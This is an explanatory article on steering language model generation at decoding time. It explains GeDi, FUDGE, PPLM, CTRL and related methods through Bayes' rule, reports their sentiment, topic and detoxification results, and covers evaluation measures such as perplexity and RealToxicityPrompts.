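# Steering Language Models with Reference Models During Generation: GeDi, DExperts, Bayes' Rule and Products of Experts

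## Next-token probabilities and the problem of controlling text

A language model estimates how likely each possible next piece of a text is, and uses those estimates to choose one piece after another. Changing the estimates therefore changes the text, even if the model itself stays the same. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) and *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) adjust a large model's estimates using other, usually smaller, language models trained on text with or without some property, such as a positive tone or abusive language. Researchers call this decoding-time control, where "decoding" means turning a model's probabilities into text.

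### How a language model writes

The pieces are tokens: fixed units, often a word or part of a word. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into them, using a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries. Call the text so far h. For every token x in the vocabulary the model computes an unnormalised score, the logit z(x), which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

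P(x | h) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(v)), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the last logit from 0 to 2 changes the probabilities to about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. Adding a number to one token's logit multiplies its probability, relative to every other token's, by the exponential of that number. Adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. GeDi and DExperts both rely on the fact that adding logits corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

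The model, or rather the program running it, then picks a token, appends it to h and repeats the computation. Models that feed on their own output like this are called autoregressive. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text of t tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(x₁ … xₜ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Choosing a token from the model's probabilities is a separate step. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of asking for the capital of Australia. A good model puts most of the probability on Canberra but leaves some on Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, so a random draw will sometimes pick one of those wrong answers. Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) avoids that error, but it tends to produce repetitive loops in longer passages.

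Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed both failures on one prompt, a mock news story about unicorns in the Andes. Searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitions of a Mexican university's name. Sampling at random from the full distribution produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle. They blamed the gibberish on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens whose small probabilities add up to too large a total. If the tail holds 5% of the probability at every step, a 20-token passage has only about a 36% chance of avoiding it.

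The usual remedy is truncation, which sets the tail's probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens; *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used k = 10. A fixed k works poorly because the number of reasonable next words can vary from one to hundreds. Holtzman and colleagues therefore proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) later gave a theoretical explanation for why truncation works. Discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a non-zero probability in the true distribution of text.

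Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it.

Roughly a dozen truncation rules are now in use. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) point out in *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* that nearly all of them keep the top of the probability-sorted vocabulary and differ only in where they cut. It is less clear how much they matter for current models. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen open models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Truncation recovered accuracy in models that collapsed at a temperature of 1.3, but brought no gain at 0.7 or 1.0 for models whose accuracy held steady. However, those questions have one right answer, while the steering experiments of 2020 and 2021 used older models on open-ended text, where the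 low-probability tail was a real problem. The tail is a particular problem for steering because a method that multiplies probabilities can make a bad token from the tail likely again.

### The control problem

In *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), a base model defines a distribution P(text), and the user wants P(text | a), the distribution of texts that have some attribute a, with everything else unchanged. The paper's example is a Spanish-to-English translation system that should produce formal English while preserving the meaning of the Spanish. The base model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, should also stay unchanged, because retraining a large model is expensive and some models are available only through an interface that returns a few probabilities.

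Generating texts and discarding those that lack the attribute is a simple and correct solution, but it is wasteful. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge unsteered samples from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About 11% were on the requested topic, so each usable text would take roughly nine drafts. Yang and Klein set a harder test, completing Shakespeare's couplets with correct metre, rhyme and a sentence ending, and GPT-2's success rate was zero on 154 opening lines.

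Asking for the attribute in a prompt did not work well at the time either. Keskar and colleagues described prompts as only a rough guide to what a model would write. Prompting has since become a standard tool. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) lists prompting, decoding algorithms and manipulation of a model's internal states as the three kinds of control that need no retraining.

### Measuring the result

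Steered text can lack the intended attribute, read badly, or come out the same every time. The experiments measure each of these failures separately.

For fluency the usual figure is perplexity. A second language model, generally larger than the one that wrote the text, assigns a probability to each token, and

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)), summed over the n tokens.

A perplexity of 25 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to score continuations by the smaller GPT-2 Large and got 25.45 without steering. Repetitive text scores lower than human writing, so Holtzman and colleagues argue that good text should have a perplexity close to the human level rather than the lowest possible. Unusual text gets a worse score even when it is good. In Yang and Klein's test, Shakespeare's own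 lines averaged 334, while GPT-2's averaged 44. A few samples with very high perplexity can also dominate an average.

Repetition improves a text's perplexity but lowers its distinct n-gram scores. An n-gram is n consecutive words, and Dist-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the length of the text. "The cat saw the cat" has three different words out of five, so its Dist-1 is 0.6. Liu and colleagues computed Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 over the 25 continuations of each prompt, whereas Dathathri and colleagues pooled all the samples for an attribute, so their scores are not comparable.

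Toxicity has its own benchmark. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took 100,000 sentences from web pages and cut each in half, so that a model could continue the first half. They scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that counts a comment as toxic when its rudeness or lack of respect or reason would probably drive others out of the conversation. Its score runs from 0 to 1. For each prompt the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and two figures come out:

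- Average maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both are worst-case figures, so they don't measure the share of output that is toxic. The smallest GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on nontoxic prompts, but if every prompt carried the same risk, it would reach that number with only about 2.6% of individual continuations being toxic.

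Perspective API's toxicity labels agreed with the researchers' own on 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Gehman and colleagues also cite evidence that such classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or is written in African American English. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that retraining the service had changed its scores enough to alter conclusions about the same models, so toxicity figures are best compared within one study, not across studies. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls the service the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, but its last day is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

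### What was available in 2020

Gehman and colleagues tried several remedies on the smallest GPT-2. The table gives the toxicity probability for each.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further training with toxicity labels, then a "nontoxic" label before the prompt | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Ban on a list of offensive words | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Fixed bonus for each token associated with non-toxic text | 0.39 | 0.80 |
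| Further training on non-toxic text (DAPT) | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Gradient updates to hidden states (PPLM), 10 continuations per prompt | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues a model's pretraining on selected text. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) developed it for a text-classification model in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, using 2 to 8 billion tokens each of biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and product reviews. It improved classification within those fields, while training on an irrelevant field usually hurt. For detoxification, Gehman and colleagues used about 150,000 non-toxic web documents. DAPT worked fairly well, but it produces a new set of weights for every attribute, and larger models take more compute to train. Yang and Klein add that the selected text differs from ordinary text in many ways besides the attribute, and the model learns those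 differences too.

That problem is clearest in CTRL, a model by Keskar and colleagues. They placed a control code, a label naming the source or type of the text, before each training passage, so that the model learned P(x | h, c), the probability of the next token given the text so far and the code c. This makes CTRL a class-conditional language model. Training the 1.63-billion-parameter model from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. The codes did affect the output. Given the opening "A knife", the horror code produced a stabbing scene and the reviews code produced a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0.

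But steering a model toward positive sentiment can also turn a story into a review. Krause and colleagues gave several models the openings of 50 book chapters and asked people to rate the continuations. When CTRL was set to positive, raters took 29% of its continuations for Amazon reviews, compared with 8% for unsteered GPT-2 XL. CTRL's average positivity on this setting was 2.86 out of 5, slightly below the 2.90 it scored when set to negative. Smaller class-conditional models that had learned sentiment from film reviews produced even more review-like text, with 55 to 65% of their continuations reading like film reviews.

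PPLM, the method of Dathathri and colleagues, does not change the model's weights. It uses a small classifier whose input is the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its logits. PPLM computes the gradient, which is the direction to shift those numbers to raise the classifier's probability for the attribute. It takes 3 to 10 such steps before each token, with a correction that keeps the token probabilities near the original ones. The share of samples on topic rose from 11% to 47%, while the text became slightly less fluent.

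PPLM is slow. Gehman and colleagues measured 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they drew only 10 continuations per prompt for it. This makes its result in the table look better, because fewer continuations mean fewer chances of a toxic one. Its toxicity probability of 0.17 over 10 continuations could be as high as 0.37 over 25. When Liu and colleagues applied PPLM to GPT-2 Large with the full 25, toxicity probability fell only from 0.520 to 0.518.

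Weighted decoding, the most direct approach, multiplies each candidate token's probability by a classifier's estimate that the text, with that token added, has the attribute, then rescales the results. An ordinary classifier has to read each candidate separately. Krause and colleagues put typical vocabularies at 20,000 tokens or more, so the classifier has to run that many times for every token written. A version that needs less computation gives each token a fixed bonus, as in the fourth row of the table, but this ignores context, so "terrible" gets the same bonus after "not" as after "simply".

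### Reference models

Weighted decoding lacks context-sensitive probabilities for every possible next token, which a language model can supply after reading h once. A classifier, by comparison, evaluates only one text each time it runs. A reference model is a second language model used to supply these probabilities. They only reweight the choices of the base model, which still supplies the knowledge and the grammar.

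A single reference model would have the same problem as CTRL, because a model trained on favourable film reviews would push every text towards the subject of film. Comparing a model of favourable reviews with a model of hostile ones largely avoids this. Both models give "cinematic" a high probability, so the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's is close to one and the word is not favoured. The ratio for "delightful" is large, so that word is favoured. Features common to both kinds of review cancel out, leaving mostly the sentiment.

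GeDi runs one class-conditional model with two opposite control codes to get two next-token distributions, then compares them to estimate how likely each candidate token is to belong to the desired class. DExperts uses two separately trained models and adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits. Both methods require all the models to share a tokenizer so that their predictions cover the same tokens. They also need the base model's next-token probabilities, but not its weights or hidden states.

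## Bayes' rule as a way to condition a model on an attribute

Bayes' rule justifies the multiplication in weighted decoding, and shows which probability the classifier has to estimate.

### Deriving the rule

The goal is P(x | h, a), the probability of the next token x given the text so far, h, and given that the text has the attribute a. The probability that x comes next and the text has the attribute factors in two ways:

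P(x, a | h) = P(x | h) × P(a | h, x) = P(a | h) × P(x | h, a)

Dividing by P(a | h) gives Bayes' rule:

P(x | h, a) = P(x | h) × P(a | h, x) / P(a | h)

The first factor, P(x | h), is the base model's ordinary next-token probability. The second, P(a | h, x), is the attribute posterior: the probability that the text has the attribute, given everything written so far plus the candidate x. The denominator P(a | h) is the same for every candidate, so nobody has to compute it. Rescaling the products to sum to one has the same effect, which is why the rule usually appears as

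P(x | h, a) ∝ P(x | h) × P(a | h, x), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose the text so far is "The film was", the attribute is a favourable opinion, and only three tokens are possible. With made-up probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Candidate | P(x \| h) | P(a \| h, x) | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| not | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
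| dull | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.58, which is P(a | h), the share of the base model's continuations of "The film was" that are favourable.

### The attribute of the finished text

"The film was not" sounds unfavourable, but it gets 0.40 in the table because the model might complete it as "The film was not bad at all". A classifier that judged only the words so far might give it 0.10, which would lower the probability of "not" from 21% to 6%. Favourable reviews would then begin this way much less often than the base model's favourable reviews do.

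The rule is therefore exact only if the second factor refers to the finished text. Written out, with y standing for a possible continuation, it is

P(a | h, x) = Σ P(y | h, x) × P(a | h, x, y), summed over every continuation y.

*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls this the expected attribute probability. For an attribute that a finished text either has or lacks, such as a correct rhyme, the last term is 1 or 0, and the sum is the probability that the model's continuation produces a text with the attribute.

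Let R be the share of possible continuations that give the finished text the attribute. At each step, the rule multiplies the base model's probability for a token by R after that token, divided by R before it. When the steps are multiplied together over a whole text, the intermediate values of R cancel, leaving R for the complete text divided by R at the start. R for a complete text is 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, so every text with the attribute has its original probability scaled up by the same constant, and every other text gets probability zero. Generating many drafts and discarding those without the attribute produces the same distribution. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, proved that no other token-by-token rule produces this distribution.

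R must be calculated as if the base model writes the rest of the text, even though the steered system will write it. A perfectly steered system always succeeds, so its success rate would be 1 after any token that leaves success possible. Using that rate would rule out tokens that make success impossible, but it would not determine how much to favour one usable token over another.

Computing the sum directly is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens. Pachet and Roy (2026) show in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They construct a model that writes random true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula, then stops immediately if the values satisfy the formula and writes one more token if they don't. The probability that its text has the shorter length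 equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Anyone who could always compute that probability efficiently could therefore count the solutions of any such formula efficiently, a problem with no known efficient method. This is a specially constructed worst case, and it leaves open how well one can approximate R for ordinary models and attributes. But it means that practical systems have to estimate R, and their samples are biased to the extent that the estimates are wrong.

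Meng and colleagues calculated how far such errors can move the distribution of sampled texts from the exact one. If every estimate of R is within a factor δ of the truth, the KL divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ, is below (2L + 2) × ln δ for a text of L tokens. For estimates within 10% and a text of 20 tokens, the limit is about 4.0. It drops to 2 × ln δ, or 0.19, if the estimates are also consistent from step to step, meaning that the estimate before a token equals the average of the estimates after it, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Small errors can therefore accumulate unless training enforces this consistency.

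The same sum appears in sampling methods that correct whole texts, such as the one in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024).

### FUDGE: learning to predict the future attribute

FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation) is the most direct implementation of the rule. Yang and Klein train a classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the complete text. A formal sentence of 20 tokens yields 20 training examples, all labelled formal, even the first, which may be just "I". The classifier's best prediction for a prefix is the share of training texts with that beginning that are formal, which is an estimate of R.

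To generate each token, FUDGE takes the base model's 200 most probable candidates and appends each one to the text so far. The classifier scores all 200 results. FUDGE then multiplies each score by the base model's probability for that candidate, rescales the products to sum to 1, and samples a token from the resulting distribution.

The training texts should come from the base model, because R describes the base model's continuations. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proved that under this condition and some technical assumptions, FUDGE's training procedure targets the correct expected value. Yang and Klein met the condition in two of their three experiments by training the classifiers on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Medium, the model they were steering.

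One of these two was the test on the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model's line had to have ten syllables, alternating unstressed and stressed (iambic metre), and a rule-based program checked the metre, rhyme and sentence ending.

| Method | Success | Grammaticality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unsteered | 0 | 0.52 | 44.3 |
| PPLM | 0 | 0.54 | 60.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium, fine-tuned | 0.21 | 0.44 | 55.8 |
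| FUDGE | 0.44 | 0.44 | 70.9 |
| Shakespeare | 0.45 | 0.29 | 333.8 |

FUDGE did this with training data that contained almost no correct couplets. When one of its lines had to rhyme with "fear", it wrote, "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." "Clear" would have made sense right after "That's", but adding "pretty" moved the rhyme from the eighth syllable to the tenth. PPLM's classifiers for metre and rhyme were very poor. Yang and Klein suspect that information about metre and rhyme is hard to extract from GPT-2's last hidden layer, the only input to PPLM's classifiers. FUDGE's classifiers use the text itself.

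The near-tie with Shakespeare means little because the checker rejects loose rhymes and contracted syllables, and a fifth of his lines contain words missing from its pronouncing dictionary. It is more useful to compare FUDGE with the exact rule, under which almost every line would pass, except in the few cases where the first line ends in a word the dictionary lacks. FUDGE scores only 0.44 because it estimates R and considers only some of the tokens. Steering also reduced the quality of the text, which was less grammatical and had higher perplexity than plain GPT-2's.

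The other experiment, on topics, tests looking ahead more directly. Yang and Klein described each of seven topics by a list of words and trained a classifier to predict whether a given word would appear later in the text. They then counted how many different words each 80-token sample used from a held-out list of related words. FUDGE averaged 0.59, PPLM 0.48 and unsteered GPT-2 0.22. Adding a fixed bonus to the listed words, which rewards only the next token, scored 0.14, mostly because the model kept repeating those words. When human raters compared FUDGE with PPLM, they judged 74% of FUDGE's samples and 45% of PPLM's to be on topic. In a sample about space, FUDGE wrote of a "mysterious ship" that would land on Earth; "ship" was not on the list, but it made a listed word likely to follow.

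In the third experiment, which translated informal Spanish into more formal English, the classifier learned from human-written sentences. The average formality score rose only from 0.45 to 0.51, while BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 16.98 to 17.96. Meng and colleagues argue that classifiers trained on outside data fit the base model badly. They trained theirs on the base model's own translations and report more formal output than FUDGE's and a BLEU score 3 points higher. Their classifier also had a different design, so the difference in training data may not explain the whole gap.

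### The cost of scoring every candidate

An ordinary classifier has to process each candidate separately, so scoring a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens at every step of an 80-token text would take four million runs.

The computation needed for each run depends on the type of classifier. A left-to-right classifier can store its results for h and process only the new token. Krause and colleagues note that a bidirectional classifier such as BERT, in which each word's representation also depends on the words after it, has to reprocess the whole text for every candidate.

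FUDGE reduces computation by using small classifiers and the shortlist of 200 tokens, which cuts the four million runs to 16,000. Generating all 420 samples of the topic experiment took at most 15 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with a few hours for PPLM. The shortlist seems to do little harm, since the topic score was 0.54, 0.59 and 0.61 with 100, 200 and 400 candidates. The shortlist also works as a truncation rule, because it excludes tokens from the unreliable tail however highly the classifier scores them. But it also excludes a token outside the shortlist when that token is the only one that leads to the attribute.

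Larger classifiers have to score fewer candidate tokens. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, used FUDGE to make Qwen2.5-72B speak simple Japanese to learners. Off-the-shelf classifiers judge complete texts, so they trained their own on prefixes of sentences labelled by difficulty. It scored only the top 50 tokens and ran on one GPU, while the language model used five. Learners understood 83.3% of the replies, compared with 39.4% when a short prompt asked for simple language and 58.3% when a detailed prompt included an example dialogue and 100 known expressions. These percentages are rough, because the study had only six learners and 36 replies per method, but the large gap suggests that this kind of steering can still do things that prompting a much newer model does not.

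Other methods avoid running the classifier on each candidate. Meng and colleagues trained a network that estimates R for every token in the vocabulary at once, and GeDi also covers the whole vocabulary by using a class-conditional language model.

Weng and colleagues' method, TRACE, instead predicts continuations with a hidden Markov model, a simple model in which the rest of the text depends only on which of 4,096 hidden states the model is in. They fit it once to samples from the base model. If the classifier is a product of one fixed weight per token, TRACE can compute the sum over all continuations exactly by splitting it into small sums. This adds about 10% to the time per token. TRACE reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026, while perplexity rose from 25.57 to 27.51. A product of token weights is a crude model of toxicity, so the result suggests that accurate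 lookahead can make up for a weak classifier. TRACE's reported lead over GeDi and DExperts is less reliable, because Weng and colleagues copied those two methods' scores from Liu and colleagues, who had measured 0.520 rather than 0.254 for the same unsteered model. Perspective API's scoring probably changed between the two measurements.

### Combining several attributes

For two attributes a and b, the second factor becomes P(a, b | h, x). Training a separate classifier for every combination would be laborious, and examples of rare combinations are hard to find. If the attributes are conditionally independent, meaning that among the continuations of h and x those with a are neither more nor less likely to have b, the factor splits into a product. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

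log P(x | h, a, b) = log P(x | h) + log P(a | h, x) + log P(b | h, x) + a constant

Yang and Klein's couplet system multiplies the probabilities from three classifiers, one each for metre, rhyme and sentence ending. These attributes are roughly independent, but words on the same topic tend to occur together. Suppose that after "rocket" 10% of continuations mention "orbit", 10% mention "launch" and 8% mention both. Multiplying gives 1%, an eighth of the true figure. Rescaling would remove this error only if every candidate token's probability were too low by the same factor. After a token unrelated to space, the two words may be independent, in which case multiplying gives the right figure for that token and "rocket" ends up with too low a probability by comparison.

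Weng and colleagues assume that attributes are independent given the complete text, so whether a text is political and whether it is toxic are separate judgements. This is easier to accept than independence given only a prefix, because much of the text is then still undecided and the same later words can settle both attributes.

They tested steering toward text that was both political and non-toxic on 7,500 prompts. Toxicity probability fell from 0.257 to 0.027 and the average score for political content rose from 0.169 to 0.344, about as much as each changed when they controlled it alone. Perplexity rose from 25.74 to 29.71. The two attributes showed no significant negative correlation in the data, so this was an easier test of independence than one with conflicting attributes would be.

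### Raising the posterior to a power

Classifiers are often unsure about short prefixes. If the attribute posterior is between 0.45 and 0.55 for every plausible token, multiplying by it hardly changes the base model's choice. A common remedy is to raise it to a power ω greater than 1:

P(x | h) × P(a | h, x)^ω, rescaled to sum to one

In logarithms this multiplies the classifier's contribution by ω. GeDi does this, and Krause and colleagues call it a heuristic.

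It is a heuristic because the squared probability of an attribute is not the probability of that attribute. Setting ω = 2 counts the same evidence twice, as if two independent classifiers had agreed. In the film example, it raises the probability of "good" from 78% to 89% and cuts that of "not" from 21% to 11%. Many of the base model's favourable reviews begin with "not", and the stronger setting removes about half of them. The result is narrower than the base model's distribution over favourable reviews because it over-represents those that look favourable early on. Yang and Klein mention the option for couplets but reject it for this reason.

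Their topic experiment does have an adjustable strength. They add up the log-probabilities of all N words on the list and multiply the sum by 4/N to approximate requiring four randomly chosen words to appear. Replacing the 4 with an 8, which doubles the exponent on the probabilities, raised the topic score from 0.59 to 0.76 and perplexity from 40.7 to 56.5.

The exponent ω has a principled interpretation, though not as part of Bayes' rule. Mudgal and colleagues look for the next-token distribution that best balances a high expected score against a small KL divergence from the base model. The solution multiplies the base model's probabilities by the exponential of a constant times the score. If the score is the logarithm of the attribute posterior, this is the formula above and the constant is ω. A larger ω allows more departure from the base model for the same gain in the attribute. Probability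 theory does not determine ω, so users have to choose it by experiment.

Some versions also change the base model's weight. Jin and colleagues add 0.8 times the classifier's logits to 0.2 times the language model's. If one treats the classifier's logits as log-probabilities, this is the same as setting ω to 4 and sampling at a temperature of 5, which would normally produce gibberish. They suspect that the text stayed fluent because the sampler chose from only 50 tokens. Fluency fell sharply when the classifier's weight exceeded 0.9.

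## GeDi: a class-conditional language model used as a classifier

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", uses a class-conditional language model to compute the attribute posterior for the whole vocabulary at once. Krause and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2020, then published a simpler version with new experiments in Findings of EMNLP 2021. Their reference model is a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on labelled text. The base model in most experiments is GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

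### One step of generation

As in CTRL, each training text starts with a control code, so the reference model learns P(x | h, c). Call the desired code c, for example "positive", and the undesired one c̄. Generating one token takes five steps:

1. The program runs the reference model on h twice in parallel, once with each code in front. Each pass gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
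2. The program keeps two running totals, the log-probability of h under c and under c̄. It adds each candidate's log-probability to both, which gives log P(h, x | c) and log P(h, x | c̄) for every x.
3. Bayes' rule turns these two numbers into the attribute posterior:
   P(c | h, x) = P(c) × P(h, x | c)^(γ/t) / [P(c) × P(h, x | c)^(γ/t) + P(c̄) × P(h, x | c̄)^(γ/t)]
4. The program raises the posterior to the power ω, multiplies it by the base model's probability for x, and rescales the products to sum to one.
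5. A filter removes the candidates with the lowest posteriors. The program picks a token from the rest and updates the two running totals.

Here t is the length of the text including x, γ is a scaling factor, and P(c) is the prior probability of the class before any text. Step 3 is arithmetic on two lists of numbers, so scoring a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes two runs of the reference model instead of 50,000 runs of a classifier.

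In principle, this way of classifying text also accounts for how the text might continue, because P(h, x | c) is the probability that a text of class c begins with these words. If the model were perfect and the exponent γ/t were 1, the posterior would be the share of training texts with this beginning that belong to class c, as in FUDGE. But GeDi's training texts are film reviews or online comments, not samples from the base model.

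### A three-token example

Suppose that t and γ are both 1, the two classes are equally likely beforehand, and there are only three candidates.

| Candidate | Base model | Positive code | Negative code | Posterior | Result, ω = 1 | Result, ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| long | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| dull | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

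The posterior for "great" is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 0.86. Multiplying each token's posterior by its base probability gives 0.171, 0.250 and 0.043, and dividing these by their sum, 0.464, gives the column for ω = 1. "Long" is still the most likely token because the base model gives it a high probability and the reference model gives it the same probability under both classes. With ω = 2, "great" becomes the most likely.

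### Dividing by the length

The exponent 1/t does not come from Bayes' rule. Krause and colleagues added it because the posterior would otherwise stay near 0 or 1 as the text grows. In an article explaining the method, they use the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" Its average loss per token (the negative log-probability) is 2.4 under the positive code and 2.9 under the negative one. Over eight tokens, counting punctuation, the difference adds up to 4, which gives a posterior of 0.98 for the positive class. Dividing the difference by the length lowers the posterior to 0.62.

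The difference matters more in longer texts. Suppose that 99 tokens have each favoured the positive class by 0.5, and that one candidate for the hundredth is neutral while another is a thousand times more likely under the negative code than under the positive one. Without the division, both posteriors differ from 1 by less than a billionth of a billionth, so there would be effectively no steering. With it, they are 0.621 for the neutral token and 0.605 for the negative one. Raising both to the power 30 cuts the negative token's chances relative to the neutral one's by about 55%. That helps to explain why Krause and colleagues used such large exponents: 30 for sentiment and for detoxifying GPT-2, 90 for detoxifying GPT-3 and 150 for topics.

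Dividing by the length also makes steering uneven. If the same two candidates compete for the tenth token instead, the same exponent cuts the negative one's relative chances by a factor of nearly 20,000. GeDi therefore steers strongly at the beginning of a text and much more weakly later, unless the text has already drifted toward the wrong class.

The preprint's scale γ, which the model learns in training, can undo part of the division. With γ = 10, the posterior of the example sentence would be 0.99 instead of 0.62. The published version omits γ, which is the same as setting it to 1.

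### The filter

The filter removes undesirable tokens, whereas weighting only makes them less likely. It sorts the candidates by posterior and keeps them from the top down until their weighted probabilities from step 4 add up to at least 1 − ρ. It then sets the others to zero and rescales. For sentiment, Krause and colleagues used ρ = 0.7, so the kept candidates need a combined probability of only 0.3. In the three-token example with ω = 1, "great" has a probability of 0.37, so it is the only token kept. With ρ = 0.5, "long" would also be kept, and the rescaled probabilities would be 0.41 for "great" and 0.59 for "long".

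GeDi's filter can keep tokens from the unreliable tail if their posteriors are high, unlike top-p sampling, which sorts tokens by the base model's probabilities. At ρ = 0.8, rescaling can make these tokens up to five times more likely.

The preprint uses ρ instead of 1 − ρ for the required share and has a second threshold, τ. The filter keeps any token whose posterior exceeds τ, even if the kept set is already large enough. This prevents it from discarding good words when nearly every candidate is acceptable.

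Krause and colleagues tested the two parts separately, adjusting the settings to keep perplexity about the same. They evaluated the results with a separate classifier based on the language model RoBERTa.

| Method | Texts with the intended sentiment | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting and filter | 96% | 8% |
| Weighting only | 86% | 13% |
| Filter only | 95% | 24% |
| Both, with a small classifier instead of a language model | 73% | 18% |

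The filter produced nearly all of the effect on sentiment, but weighting was more important for toxicity. In the last row, a small recurrent network with 600 hidden units scored every candidate separately. It was slightly slower and less effective than GeDi, and its sentiment texts had a higher perplexity, 16.6 against 13.5. This suggests that GeDi benefits from a classifier that is better as well as faster, though its reference model was also much larger and started from pretrained GPT-2.

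### Detoxified texts that ended early

In the preprint's detoxification experiment, Krause and colleagues found that some samples ended too early. The likely reason is that a single word can make a text toxic, so a text is safely non-toxic only once it has ended. The end-of-text token therefore had a higher posterior for the non-toxic class than ordinary words did, and the large exponent made this modest advantage decisive.

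They fixed this with a class bias b, which shifts the prior. Each class's prior is proportional to exp(b), so a bias of 2 for the non-toxic class raises its prior from 0.5 to 0.88. Suppose that before the change an ordinary word had a posterior of 0.6 and the end marker had 0.8. With ω = 30, the end marker's probability relative to the word is multiplied by about 5,600. The bias raises the two posteriors to 0.92 and 0.97, which reduces that factor to about 5. A clearly toxic word with a posterior of 0.1 rises only to 0.45, so its probability relative to the ordinary word is still more than a billion times lower than under the base model.

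They also had to raise τ to 0.97, because the bias increases every posterior and a lower threshold would have let too many tokens through the filter.

### Cancelling the subject of the training data

GeDi's posterior depends only on how the two codes' probabilities compare. Suppose that the reference model's probability for a token is the product of two factors: d, for how well the token suits film reviews in general, and s, for how well it suits the class. Then

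P(x | h, c) / P(x | h, c̄) = (d × s_c) / (d × s_c̄) = s_c / s_c̄

and d cancels out at every token, including those already in the running totals. A neutral film word such as "cinematic" stays as rare as the base model makes it.

The cancellation is exact only if d is the same for both classes. If most reviews that mention sequels were hostile, the classifier would treat "sequel" as a negative word in any text, including a history book.

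Krause and colleagues illustrate the effect with the opening of a book chapter in which a woman named Tracy welcomes visitors to her office. When they generated text directly from the reference model with the positive code, the passage turned into a film review praising Jennifer Aniston, with the web-page formatting of the review site. When the same model guided GPT-2 XL, the scene continued in the office and Tracy talked warmly about her work with young girls. With the codes reversed, Tracy "snapped angrily" at her guests. The negative version does compare her words to a bad horror film script, but the comparison is part of the story.

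### Training the reference model

The ordinary way to train a class-conditional model is to make it predict each text given its label. For a text of T tokens with label c, this generative loss is

L_g = −(1/T) × log P(x₁ … x_T | c), averaged over the training texts.

The preprint adds a discriminative loss, which measures how well the model classifies complete texts by Bayes' rule:

L_d = −log P(c | x₁ … x_T), averaged in the same way.

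The total loss is λL_g + (1 − λ)L_d, where λ is between 0 and 1. To compute L_d for a text, the model has to process the text with every control code, including the wrong ones.

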